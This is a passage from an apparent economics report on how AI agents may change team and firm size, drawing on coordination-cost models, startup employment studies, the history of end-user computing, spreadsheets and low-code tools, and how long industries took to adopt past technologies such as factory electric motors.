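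Managers make more mistakes as they take on more activities, so a firm grows only until organising one more activity costs as much as buying it from outside. An invention can lower both costs, and firms grow or shrink depending on which falls more. Coase's example was the telephone, which makes it easier both to run a distant branch and to buy from a distant supplier.

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published 1992) applies similar reasoning to teams. People get better at a task when they specialise, but specialists have to coordinate their work. For example, most paediatricians treat all kinds of childhood illness because parents often don't know what is wrong and would otherwise have to visit several doctors. Becker and Murphy count everyone who cooperates on a product as one team, even if they work for different firms. By that definition,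 Medvi's team includes its suppliers' doctors and pharmacists as well as the two brothers.

Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drew on his experience of managing IBM's OS/360 operating system to describe the effort that coordination adds to software projects. Each new worker needs training, which takes a fixed amount of effort per person. Communication grows faster than the size of the team. If everyone's part must fit with everyone else's, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them, so three people have 3 and ten people have 45. Cutting a team from ten to three removes 70% of the people and 93% of the links. These link counts are upper limits, since a good manager divides the work so that most people rarely need to consult each other.

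### Cheaper coordination can make teams larger

Becker and Murphy's theory implies that if AI lowers coordination costs, teams will grow, because it becomes worthwhile to have more specialists work together. People often argue instead that lower coordination costs will make teams smaller.

A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose each member of a team of *n* people has a net output of

A × n^θ − c(n − 1)

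*A* is what a person produces alone, θ measures how much specialising helps, and *c* is what each member loses by coordinating with one colleague. A team is at its best size when the gain from one more colleague equals the loss from coordinating with them, which gives n = (θA/c)^(1/(1 − θ)). With A = 100, θ = 0.5 and c = 25, the best size is (50/25)² = 4 people. These numbers are invented, and the table changes them in several ways that AI might.

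| | A | θ | c | Best team size | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 4 | 125 |
| Coordination costs half as much | 100 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 16 | 213 |
| Everyone produces twice as much | 200 | 0.5 | 25 | 16 | 425 |
| Output and coordination costs both double | 200 | 0.5 | 50 | 4 | 250 |
| One person can do most specialists' work | 300 | 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 300 |

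In this model, teams shrink only when AI reduces the advantage of specialising, as in the last row, or when coordination costs grow faster than output. The case for solo founders therefore depends mainly on whether one person can cover design, code and marketing well enough. Historically, work has mostly become more specialised. Becker and Murphy report that at most 15% of American doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% when they wrote, and they attribute such changes to the growth of knowledge.

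*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that agents raise coordination costs because each person produces more work that colleagues must fit into their own. If agents multiply each person's output by τ, the cost of adding a person is β + γτ, where β is the ordinary cost of another colleague and γ is the burden each unit of output puts on the others. The paper predicts that five engineers with strong agents can match 50 without them. Its argument is theoretical, but the claim about coordination costs fits the company that He and colleagues studied, where the load on each reviewer doubled.

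### Agents that search and negotiate

A person can also stay small by buying services instead of hiring. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity*, a 2025 book chapter, that AI agents could make this much cheaper by finding suppliers, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that suppliers keep to them. A solo founder's agent could ask 20 printing firms for quotes overnight, compare the terms and follow up on late deliveries.

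But AI agents can also lower coordination costs inside large firms, for example by scheduling staff and tracking work. As with the telephone in Coase's analysis, lower costs of using the market favour small firms only if costs inside large firms fall by less.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. When sending an enquiry takes almost no effort, suppliers receive far more of them and have to work out which are serious, as employers already do with AI-written job applications. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. Platforms may block outside agents and offer their own, which could steer customers towards products the platform prefers. Fake identities also become easier to create, so buyers and sellers may need better proof of who they are dealing with.

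An agent also has to know what its user wants. House sellers mostly care about price and speed, while buyers may care about dozens of things, such as the commute and the light in the kitchen. For the same reason, it should be easier for an agent to buy web hosting than to choose a designer whose taste suits the product. The chapter is a forecast, and one author worked for Amazon while writing it.

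### Who gains when AI joins a team

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why teams often have layers. Production workers learn to handle common problems and pass unusual ones to specialists, so the specialists don't spend time on routine work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this model. In this version, a person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve. Workers who get stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", which takes the solver's time whether or not the solver knows the answer.

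Suppose a beginner can solve 30% of problems, an expert can solve 80%, and each request for help takes a quarter as long as a problem. The beginner needs help with 70% of problems, so the expert can support 1/(0.25 × 0.7) = 5.7 beginners. Together they solve 5.7 × 0.8 = 4.6 problems, compared with 2.5 if they worked separately. If the expert earns the value of 1.2 problems, each beginner earns the value of 0.59.

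Now suppose AI agents can solve 60% of problems by themselves. Computing power is plentiful in the model, so competition sets an agent's price at what it can earn alone, which is 0.6. The expert can support 1/(0.25 × 0.4) = 10 agents, which solve 8 problems with her help. She pays 6 for them and keeps 2, so she stops helping the beginners. They have to get help from the AI or from someone who knows less than she does, and their income falls. If the AI can instead solve 90% of problems, it knows more than the expert. The beginners gain because it helps them better than she did, and she earns the most by doing routine work and asking it for help.

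| Share of problems the person can solve | Income before AI | With AI that solves 60% | With AI that solves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (beginner) | 0.59 | At most 0.55 | At least 0.74 |
| 80% (expert) | 1.20 | 2.00 | About 0.87 |
| 100% (top expert) | Up to 4 | 4 | 4 |

AI that can only give advice cannot do any work alone, so in this example its price falls to almost nothing, and the beginner keeps nearly all the value of its help. Experts can't employ it as a worker, and they have to compete with it as advisers. Ide and Talamàs conclude that advice-only AI mostly helps the least knowledgeable, while autonomous AI mostly helps the most knowledgeable and produces more in total. Beginners can still gain from autonomous AI if it knows as much as the people who used to help them.

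This fits much of the evidence on individuals. The customer-support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied only suggested replies, and it helped weaker workers most. Claude Code carries out work itself, and people who knew their task well got more from it than novices did. A solo founder with coding agents resembles the expert with ten AI workers.

The model leaves out two things that matter to that founder. Ide and Talamàs assume there is always more work worth doing, but app store users have not wanted many more apps. They also rank people and AI on a single scale of knowledge. Their later paper, *The Turing Valley* (2024), allows people and AI to know different things, so that together they can solve problems neither could solve alone. For example, an accountant who knows the exceptions in month-end accounts could work with an agent that knows Python. Domain experts have a better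 chance in this model than in the simpler one.

### Work moves to the boundaries between products

Brooks argued that two programmers in a garage had not replaced large teams, even though small groups seemed to write code much faster, because they were making different things. A program that only has to work for its author takes the least work. By his rule of thumb, making it reliable and clear enough for anyone to use takes at least three times as much, and so does making it work as part of a larger system. Doing both takes about nine times as much. AI may have changed these ratios, but someone still has to do the extra work.

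A dental practice might use ten tools, each made by a different solo developer, for tasks such as bookings, reminders, invoices and stock. If every tool had to exchange data with every other, there would be 45 connections, the same number as between ten people in one team. If each developer changed their tool's data format twice a year, and each change broke all nine of that tool's connections, there would be 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 repairs a year. In reality, many of the tools would not need to be connected, but the developers would have no shared manager to warn them of changes.

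If each tool only has to translate its data to and from a standard format, the same changes cause just 20 repairs a year. Agents can probably write most of these repairs cheaply. But Brooks warned that parts that work separately can fail in combination, and if two versions of each of the ten tools are in use, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to test.

People also have to agree on a standard. In the dental practice, a "customer" could be the child being treated or the parent who pays. An agent can convert one meaning into the other once the developers have decided which to use, but the decision affects all ten of them. A large platform could impose a standard and save everyone the negotiation, but this would give it power over the small developers, much as Apple has over makers of iPhone apps.

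Using ten tools from different companies also makes data security and support harder. If each tool has a 2% chance of leaking data in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. When an invoice is wrong, the makers of the booking, treatment and billing tools may blame each other, leaving the dentist to find the fault. A single supplier of all ten functions may be slow and expensive, but it can't blame another company.

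The same thing can happen inside one company. Suppose eight departments each need a tool to keep track of customers. A department can build one in 15 hours by hand or two hours with AI. By Brooks's rule, a tool that suits all eight takes three times as long to build, and the departments need another 40 hours to agree on what it should do.

| Hours of work | Eight separate tools | One shared tool |
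|---|---|---|
| Building by hand | 120 | 85 |
| Building with AI | 16 | 46 |
| Building with AI, plus a year of reconciling customer lists | 112 | 46 |

AI makes it more appealing for each department to build its own tool, because it cuts the time needed to build a tool but not the time needed to agree on a shared one. If staff then spent a hypothetical eight hours a month working out which customer list is right, the company would lose more time than it saved. The departments might not notice, since each saved time on its own tool. Good measurements of the time lost this way with AI-built tools don't seem to exist yet.

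### What happened at startups

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured whether startups shrank, using a sample of 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with 11 employees on average. An April 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title quotes the paper's abstract.

The researchers used LinkedIn profiles to identify each startup's jobs just before ChatGPT came out, then estimated the share of those jobs' tasks that generative AI could help with. The average was 31%. They compared more and less exposed startups before and after the release, allowing for trends in each industry and state. Their headline figures are for a startup with 100% exposure, which almost none have. The last column scales these figures to a ten-percentage-point difference, a more typical gap between two startups.

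| Outcome after ChatGPT | 100% exposure against none | 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −7.5% | −0.8% |
| Code contributions on GitHub | +64% | About +5–6% |
| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales per employee | About +20% | About +2% |
| Chance of raising venture capital | +21% | About +2% |
| Chance of a late-stage funding round | +59% | About +6% |

The paper reports that employment falls 3.1% at a startup with median exposure, but this estimate uses a median of 40.5%, while the median in the paper's summary statistics is 31%. At 31% exposure, the fall is 2.4%, or about a quarter of one job in an 11-person startup.

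The cuts fell mostly on junior staff and non-managers. More exposed startups hired at about the same rate as before but lost people faster. Those who left often took longer to find work or moved to lower-paid jobs, and they were no more likely than before to found companies. Startups whose founders had computer science degrees cut about 19% of their staff at full exposure, compared with 3% to 5% where founders had no technical background. So founders who already knew how to program were best able to replace employees with AI.

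This pattern fits Garicano's hierarchy, with AI doing some of the routine work and experienced people staying to handle the rest. But the timing is a little suspicious, because employment began to fall in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, when the tool was weak and rising interest rates were making it harder to raise money. Gupta and colleagues found no difference in earlier trends, and the result held when they left out startups with venture capital, which makes a funding squeeze a less likely explanation. The GitHub data cover only 20% of the startups and the sales data only 45%. All the data end by August 2025, before the best agents came out.

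The data also can't show whether the startups had less coordinating to do. LinkedIn profiles don't reliably show which contractors and suppliers a startup uses, so one that replaced an employee with a bought service would look smaller even if just as many people worked on its product.

The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* also reports smaller firms, with startups built around AI 25% smaller than others and employing about 15% lower shares of both entry-level workers and managers. The lower share of managers is consistent with small teams needing less coordination, but Gupta and colleagues found that this share rose slightly in more exposed markets. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied more than 280,000 American firms, not only startups, and found that junior employment fell sharply at those that adopted generative AI.

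There are also more firms. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the number of new startups rose 6% in the more exposed markets while the average startup became 4% smaller, leaving total employment about the same. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found 20% more new startups in more exposed industries and a net rise in employment. If more, smaller firms do the work, more of the coordination has to happen between firms.

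### What one person can run

A capable engineer with agents can already do much of the work of a small team. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an experienced engineer who worked on a large company's existing software with several agents, each with a different role. The engineer made the high-stakes decisions and helped write the specification and the core code, while an agent worked alone on less central parts. This is a single case, and the engineer's company already had customers, support staff and lawyers.

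*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents* (2026) simulated mixed teams of people and agents to find the cheapest combination. In most scenarios the people cost more than the agents, and most of the spending on agents went to checking quality, because preventing faults was cheaper than dealing with them later. A small team therefore saves less when faults are expensive.

The number of people a product needs depends on its connections to other systems, how much damage a fault can cause and how quickly someone has to respond.

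| Product | Can one person run it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for its maker or a few colleagues | Yes | Users can ask the maker directly, and a day without it costs little |
| A small app that reads and writes ordinary files | Usually | It has few connections, and large suppliers can provide hosting and payments |
| An online shop or clinic that buys in most services | Partly | The owner can stay alone only because suppliers employ the other people |
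| Payroll for companies in many countries | Probably not | Tax rules keep changing in each country, and mistakes affect wages on a fixed date |
| Hospital records | No | Laboratories, pharmacies and wards depend on it, and a fault at night can harm patients |

Some products need more hours of work than one person can supply. A week has 168 hours, so a service that always needs someone on duty takes at least 168/40 = 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays or illness. Shlomo covered Base44 by himself with alarms through the night, and sold it after a few months. Agents could take over much of the overnight monitoring and wake the owner only for serious faults, which would let one person run more products than today. A customer such as a hospital would still need to know who would respond if the owner were ill.

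## What happened when earlier tools let non-specialists build?

Departments in large companies were making their own software decades before AI could write it. Since the 1970s, simpler programming languages, spreadsheets and drag-and-drop app builders have each let people outside the computer department do part of its work. Employers took years to decide how to handle the software these people made. The programmers and accountants whose jobs looked most at risk generally prospered, at least for a few decades.

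### End-user computing

In the 1970s, most companies kept their data on a central computer, and the data processing department wrote the programs for it. Other departments often faced a backlog of about three years, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Computer End-User Support in the Air Force* (Casey and Kveene, 1991). Software companies began to sell *fourth-generation languages*, which let users ask for a result, such as last month's sales by region, without spelling out every step.

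Martin (1982) made the best-known case for tools that let non-specialists build software, in *Application development without programmers*. He argued that programmers were becoming so scarce relative to computers that most computers would have to do at least some of their work without programmers (quoted in Wilfrid, 2020, *A Brief History of Low-Code Development Platforms*). In a preface that Willison reproduced on his blog, Martin also expected many programmers to resist the change instinctively.

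Rockart and Flannery (1981), in *The Management of End User Computing*, studied what users did with the tools by visiting seven companies. They described one in detail, a maker of information-processing products that they called APEX. Its employees could connect to a central computer and program it in APL, a compact language suited to calculation. This use had grown from nothing in the early 1970s to more than 3,000 users and 25% of the budget for running the company's computers. Casey and Kveene cite a later estimate by Rockart and Flannery that end-user computing was growing by 50% to 90% a year, compared with 5% to 15% for traditional data processing.

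Most of these "end users" did not program, however. Rockart and Flannery sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Share of users | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated users | 70–80% | Ran programs that other people had written |
| Sophisticated users | About 10% | Wrote programs for their own work |
| Local support groups | 5–10% | Wrote programs for colleagues, in some cases for over 80% of their time |
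| Professional support staff | Under 5% | Wrote and maintained programs for a whole division |

When APL arrived at APEX, more people wrote their own programs. Then each department found that one or two analysts were good at it, and everyone else began bringing them requests. Programming became specialised again, as Becker and Murphy's theory of teams would predict, but the new specialists worked in the planning or marketing department.

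Non-specialists often had an advantage as builders because they knew the business. Sisson's *Managing Microcomputers and End-User Computing* describes a cost analyst at a steel company who had worked in sales. Nobody had been able to explain why profits varied from month to month. The analyst knew that the company reported profit only by product line, and that one line made up 60% of its business. He used a terminal and a fourth-generation language to work out the profit on each product in that line within a few days.

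Users could also find out what they wanted by building it. EDP Analyzer (1983), a trade newsletter, described bank employees who disliked an old system but could not write the full specification that the data processing department required, so they asked a support team to help them build a replacement.

Problems came later, when other people depended on the programs. At APEX, one employee in marketing and sales had written the program that set regional sales targets, which determined salespeople's bonuses. He had not documented it, and the company's standards did not require him to, because they applied only to "critical" systems and users decided which systems were critical. Rockart and Flannery also found that people retyped data the company already held and wrote programs that colleagues had already written. Members of the local support groups worried about their careers, because they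 did not count as programmers but were falling behind in finance or market research.

### How companies responded

IBM devised the main remedy, the *information centre*, in about 1974. It was a walk-in office where staff taught employees to use the new tools and helped them when they got stuck. According to INPUT (1985), a market research firm, the idea did not become widely accepted until the early 1980s. Casey and Kveene cite a count of 2,100 centres by 1984.

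The arrival of personal computers in offices made it harder to oversee what non-specialists built. Butler Cox Foundation's *End-User Computing* (1982), based on research in five European countries, found that few of the organisations it surveyed had a clear policy on buying and using small computers, and most saw no need to train users in system design. Pyburn's *Managing Personal Computer Use* (1986), a study of eight firms, warned that too much control could drive users "underground", where no standards applied, while too little led to poor programs. Security firms have found a similar problem with employees' unauthorised use of AI app builders.

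By the end of the decade some companies had given up their centres. Cohen (1990) reported in *Information Centres in the 1990s* that Quaker Oats had closed its centre because it had served its purpose. At Corning, the glass and ceramics maker, the number of users had grown to 3,000 since 1981, and in 1988 top management froze budgets. The support team surveyed one department and learned that people would rather ask a colleague than call the helpline. It gave the most helpful colleagues an official part-time role, while professional staff stayed in charge of the large systems and the choice of technology. Corning took seven years or more to reach an arrangement that seemed to work, and it was still testing it in 1990.

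### Spreadsheets and accounting jobs

VisiCalc, the first successful electronic spreadsheet, went on sale in 1979. Before then, changing one number in a paper budget meant recalculating every dependent figure by hand. A spreadsheet did this immediately, so anyone who understood a budget could build a working model of it without realizing they were programming.

The software replaced many of the people who did the arithmetic. According to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, the American radio programme Planet Money counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980, but 600,000 more accountants. The programme's explanation, in a transcript carried by WFAE (2015), is that once it was cheap to ask what would happen if a company hired more staff or charged less, clients asked far more often. If an analysis takes a tenth of the time but clients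 want 20 times as many, accountants have twice as much work.

These counts cannot show how much of the change spreadsheets caused. Companies also bought payroll and bookkeeping software in those years. The American labour force grew by nearly half, so the number of accountants would probably have risen anyway. That growth makes the fall in the number of clerks more striking. The clerks who lost their jobs did not necessarily become accountants, since the two jobs require different qualifications.

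The accountants' advantage has also weakened. *Technological Investment and Accounting* (Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, 2024) compared American industries between 2009 and 2019. An 11% rise in an industry's software spending, typical for a year, was associated with 0.8% more jobs for accounting graduates, 1.7% for other business graduates and 2.4% for finance graduates. As software spending grew, finance graduates' pay rose and accounting graduates' pay fell slightly. Among accounting graduates, the oldest quarter did worse and those who had also studied a technical subject did better.

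Friedman and colleagues conclude that software now replaces more accounting work than it creates, relative to other business jobs. They doubt that strict licensing rules explain the decline, because a shortage of accountants would have pushed pay up. More recently, the number of accountants has fallen outright. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites an analysis of official data that found about 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier. Accounting, the best-known example of a profession that gained from automation, therefore gained for roughly 40 years and has since lost part of that gain.

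### Spreadsheet errors

People who build spreadsheets make mistakes at about the same rate as professional programmers. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and found errors in 3.9% of cells on average. Four large collections of inspections of professional code found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines.

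A small error rate matters because each result depends on many cells. If a fraction *e* of cells are wrong and a total depends on *n* of them, the chance that the total is wrong is

1 − (1 − e)^n

Checking a spreadsheet catches fewer errors than most people expect. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected a spreadsheet found 60% of its errors on average. The table applies these figures to two sizes of spreadsheet.

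| Checks | Cells still wrong | Total wrong, 25 linked cells | Total wrong, 100 linked cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 63% | 98% |
| One person | 1.6% | 33% | 79% |
| Two people | 0.6% | 14% | 47% |
| Three people | 0.2% | 6% | 22% |

The later rows are optimistic because they assume that each checker finds 60% of the errors that earlier checkers missed. In practice, people tend to miss the same errors. In one experiment that Panko describes, three of the 14 errors were found by fewer than 10% of experienced developers. Software companies inspect important code in teams of three to five for this reason, but few companies inspect spreadsheets this way.

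Field evidence is consistent with the calculation. Panko lists 85 spreadsheets in actual use that auditors examined intensively, and 94% contained errors. The sample is probably not typical, because companies tend to pay for audits of large or important spreadsheets. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* also questions whether laboratory results apply to the workplace, where people know the subject and may notice an absurd result. An error in a cell does not necessarily change a decision, but Panko found that builders were overconfident in every study that examined their confidence.

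A case at JPMorgan shows how a wrong formula can survive among experts. In early 2012, traders in the bank's London investment office held enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank monitored these positions partly by *value at risk*, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January the office adopted a new model for the estimate. The analyst who built it had never made such a model before. It was a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand.

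The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that one spreadsheet formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula gave 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8% instead of the correct 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the formula halved every change and made the market look less volatile than it was.

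The office's reported risk fell by about half when it adopted the model, and the traders later lost roughly $6.2 billion. The formula was one of several faults in the model and its supervision, so nobody can say how much of the loss it caused. But it produced a plausible number, and the bank's reviewers had approved the model. By then companies had been using spreadsheets for 33 years. Since 2002, American law had required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, which had led many auditors to examine spreadsheets for the first time.

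### Low-code tools and desktop publishing

*Low-code* tools let people make business apps by arranging ready-made parts on a screen, with little or no programming. Typical apps are request forms, approval systems and small databases. Datavail, a database services company, dates the term to 2016 but traces the idea to the fourth-generation languages of the 1970s and 1980s. Much of what companies publish about low-code comes from firms that sell it, and good evidence on prices or professional jobs is scarce.

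The failures are better documented. In 2021 the security firm UpGuard found that 47 organisations had exposed 38 million records, including Covid-19 contact-tracing data, through websites built with Microsoft's Power Apps. The makers had published lists of data without turning on the setting that restricted who could read them, which was off by default. Microsoft first replied that the product was working as designed, but within months it turned the setting on by default for new sites and released a tool for checking old ones. Lovable's users later made almost the same mistake by leaving out database access rules.

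The response was much quicker than the ones at APEX and Corning because it did not depend on each employer. When a vendor changes a default, every later app gets the change, even if its builder has never heard of the problem. But existing apps remain exposed until someone checks them.

Desktop publishing was harder on professionals. From 1985, a personal computer, a laser printer and a page-layout program let an office worker produce a newsletter that had previously needed a typesetter. Typesetting largely disappeared as a separate trade, while graphic designers adopted the new tools and kept their jobs. Organisations also tried to improve what amateurs made. Cohen reports that Los Angeles County, which had 80,000 employees, produced a booklet with sample page layouts for its departments.

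### What happened to the professionals

In all these cases, people took up the tools mainly for their own work or their department's, usually because the official route was slow or expensive. They cared more about getting an answer than about whether anyone else could maintain the result. *End User Software Engineering* distinguishes such people from professional programmers by this difference in goals.

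The number of non-specialists who built software became very large. In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million "end-user programmers" by 2005. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005) showed that his method had counted people who used a computer at work. It gave a more careful forecast for 2012 of 90 million computer users at work, of whom over 55 million would use spreadsheets or databases and over 13 million would describe themselves as programmers. It forecast fewer than 3 million professional programmers, so amateurs would outnumber professionals by more than four to one, even counting only those who would call themselves programmers.

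Yet professional employment grew the whole time. According to the Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology*, the number of information technology workers in the United States rose from 781,000 in 1980 to 4.6 million in 2014. Some of that increase came from the Bureau adding occupations to the category, but the increase is far too large for that to explain all of it.

The number of professionals kept growing, partly because amateurs gave them more to do. Cohen describes how companies connected their personal computers to each other and to the central system, so a fault could come from several places and users no longer knew whom to ask. Users had also never taken on most of the harder work, such as systems for payroll or for recording every sale.

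Clerks and typesetters fared much worse than programmers and accountants because their jobs consisted mostly of steps that the new tools performed, which left them little other work to move to. This history gives reason for optimism about people who decide what to build and check whether it is right, but much less about people who carry out well-defined instructions.

### How far the analogy holds

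Coding agents resemble the earlier tools in who uses them and why, but three differences make the history less useful for predicting what comes next.

Even a skilled user of spreadsheet software can build only spreadsheets. APL was a general programming language, but most people at APEX never learned it. Sarkar, who studies programming by non-specialists, argues that generative AI could let them build a wider range of things without learning to code. If so, many of the 70% to 80% who only ran other people's programs could now make their own and publish them to strangers as well as colleagues. The harm from a bad program at APEX stayed mostly inside the company, but a web app that leaks data can harm people who have never heard of its maker.

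AI tools are also improving faster than earlier tools did. SuperCalc, a popular spreadsheet, gained 126 features in about ten years, according to Cohen, but users still had to write and check the formulas themselves. With coding agents, the share of sessions spent on repairs fell sharply within months. Companies could take a decade to settle their rules on personal computers because a rule written in 1985 still made sense in 1988. A rule about AI-written code, such as requiring a person to read every line, may be obsolete within a year. Better agents could also make the old problems easier to fix. An agent can read an undocumented program like the one that set APEX's sales targets and explain what it calculates, though it may not be able to tell why the company wanted it that way.

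The most important difference between earlier tools and coding agents is in the work they leave for professionals. In the 1980s, programmers could leave reports and small models to users because users' tools couldn't handle large systems. Coding agents work on large systems too, and professional developers are among their heaviest users, so programmers can't count on moving to harder programming. They may instead move towards deciding what to build, checking it and taking responsibility for it, as accountants moved from adding up figures to advising clients. But the recent record of accounting suggests that software can move into the new work too.

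The effect of letting more people build depends heavily on how much useful software remains unwritten. In 1980 the unmet demand was clear, because departments waited years for software and paid extra to run inefficient programs of their own. New builders helped meet that demand, and professionals still had more than enough work. The flat use of new apps suggests that app stores have no such shortage now. Companies may still have one internally, because many small tasks were never worth a programmer's time, but requests that employees never thought to make don't appear in any queue.

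## How long did industries take to absorb earlier technologies?

Corning, a single company, took at least seven years to settle how its staff should use personal computers. Economists have measured similar adjustments across whole countries and industries over the past two centuries. Most took decades, although the delay has been shrinking. Some economists attribute the delay to the cost of reorganising work, while others argue that people were right to wait for a better or cheaper version. Which explanation is right matters for coding agents, because they are already cheap and need no new buildings.

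### Measured speeds

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated an *adoption lag* for each technology in each country, the number of years between its invention and its adoption there. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the version published in 2010, the average was 45.

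The lags vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explain 54% of the variation, and differences between countries explain 18%. Newer technologies had shorter lags, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later they were invented. This trend was about as strong before 1950 as after it.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of its estimates.

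| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Tractors and solar power took much longer than the trend predicts from their dates of invention, so it is a poor guide to any single technology, including AI. The formula that Fink and colleagues fitted to all their technologies implies a lag of about eight years for something invented in 2022. Their formula for inventions since 1990 implies less than two years, but it is based on three generations of mobile phone networks.

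The dates are indirect estimates, because few countries recorded when they first used each technology. Comin and Hobijn inferred them from how use grew later. Use tends to rise steeply soon after a technology arrives and more slowly afterwards, so a country where growth in use is still slowing sharply probably adopted the technology recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. For nearly a third of the 1,278 cases, the method gave a date more than ten years before the technology was invented, and they discarded those cases.

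An adoption lag also says little about how much people use a technology once they have it. Fink and colleagues separate the two with an equation like this one:

log of use = a + b*t* + c × ln(*t* − *v* − *D*)

Here *t* is the current year, *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. A longer lag changes the shape of the curve. Lighter use lowers *a*, which permanently shifts the whole curve down.

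*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that the gap between rich and poor countries in how long they take to adopt new technologies has narrowed, while the gap in how heavily they use each one has widened. It estimates that these two changes account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between these countries since 1820. Fink and colleagues put technology use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones by one calculation and 44% by another. They report that developing economies have caught up in mobile networks, but their data measure how many people a network covers, not how many use it.

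AI shows a similar pattern, since countries differ much more in how heavily people use Claude than in how many people have tried an AI product.

Countries are also a crude unit for studying industries. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri cite studies of how long a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. A group of 21 innovations took 15 years, and most of a group of 265 took between 15 and 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years. Hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farms adopted from the 1930s, took only 4 to 12 years, depending on the place. Farmers could try it on one field and plant it with the machinery they already had.

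### Electric motors in factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in *Computer and Dynamo* by comparing the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. He called both "general purpose engines", and whole systems of production had to form around them before the gains appeared. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about David's work, cites his figures showing that around 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

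*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories ran their machines. One engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

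Manufacturers first used electric motors in factories in 1883. Initially they replaced the steam engine with a single motor and kept the same shafts, belts and rows of machines. In the 1890s some firms moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady used 43 motors this way. *Unit drive*, with a motor on every machine, came last and became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

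| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% | 75 |

Electricity supplied half of factory power by 1919, but productivity growth had not picked up. The direct savings were too small to matter much. Power usually made up 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, so it saved at most about 0.75% of total cost (0.25 × 3%).

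The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where the belts had been, light the room properly and extend the building without stopping production. In 1901 an engineering professor, F.B. Crocker, summarised reports from manufacturers who had raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts gave these reports at technical meetings, so they probably left out disappointing results. But even half that gain would be worth far more than the saving on coal.

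Owners had several reasons to wait before rebuilding. Few would write off equipment that still worked, so the new designs appeared mainly in new plants. One shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Cheap power from utilities came late too. Manufacturers bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

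Devine shows that productivity and unit drive rose together, but he does not estimate how much of the productivity growth motors caused, and factories also changed in other ways during the 1920s. David later defended the comparison with computers against sceptics who thought the two technologies had little in common.

### Cotton mills in France

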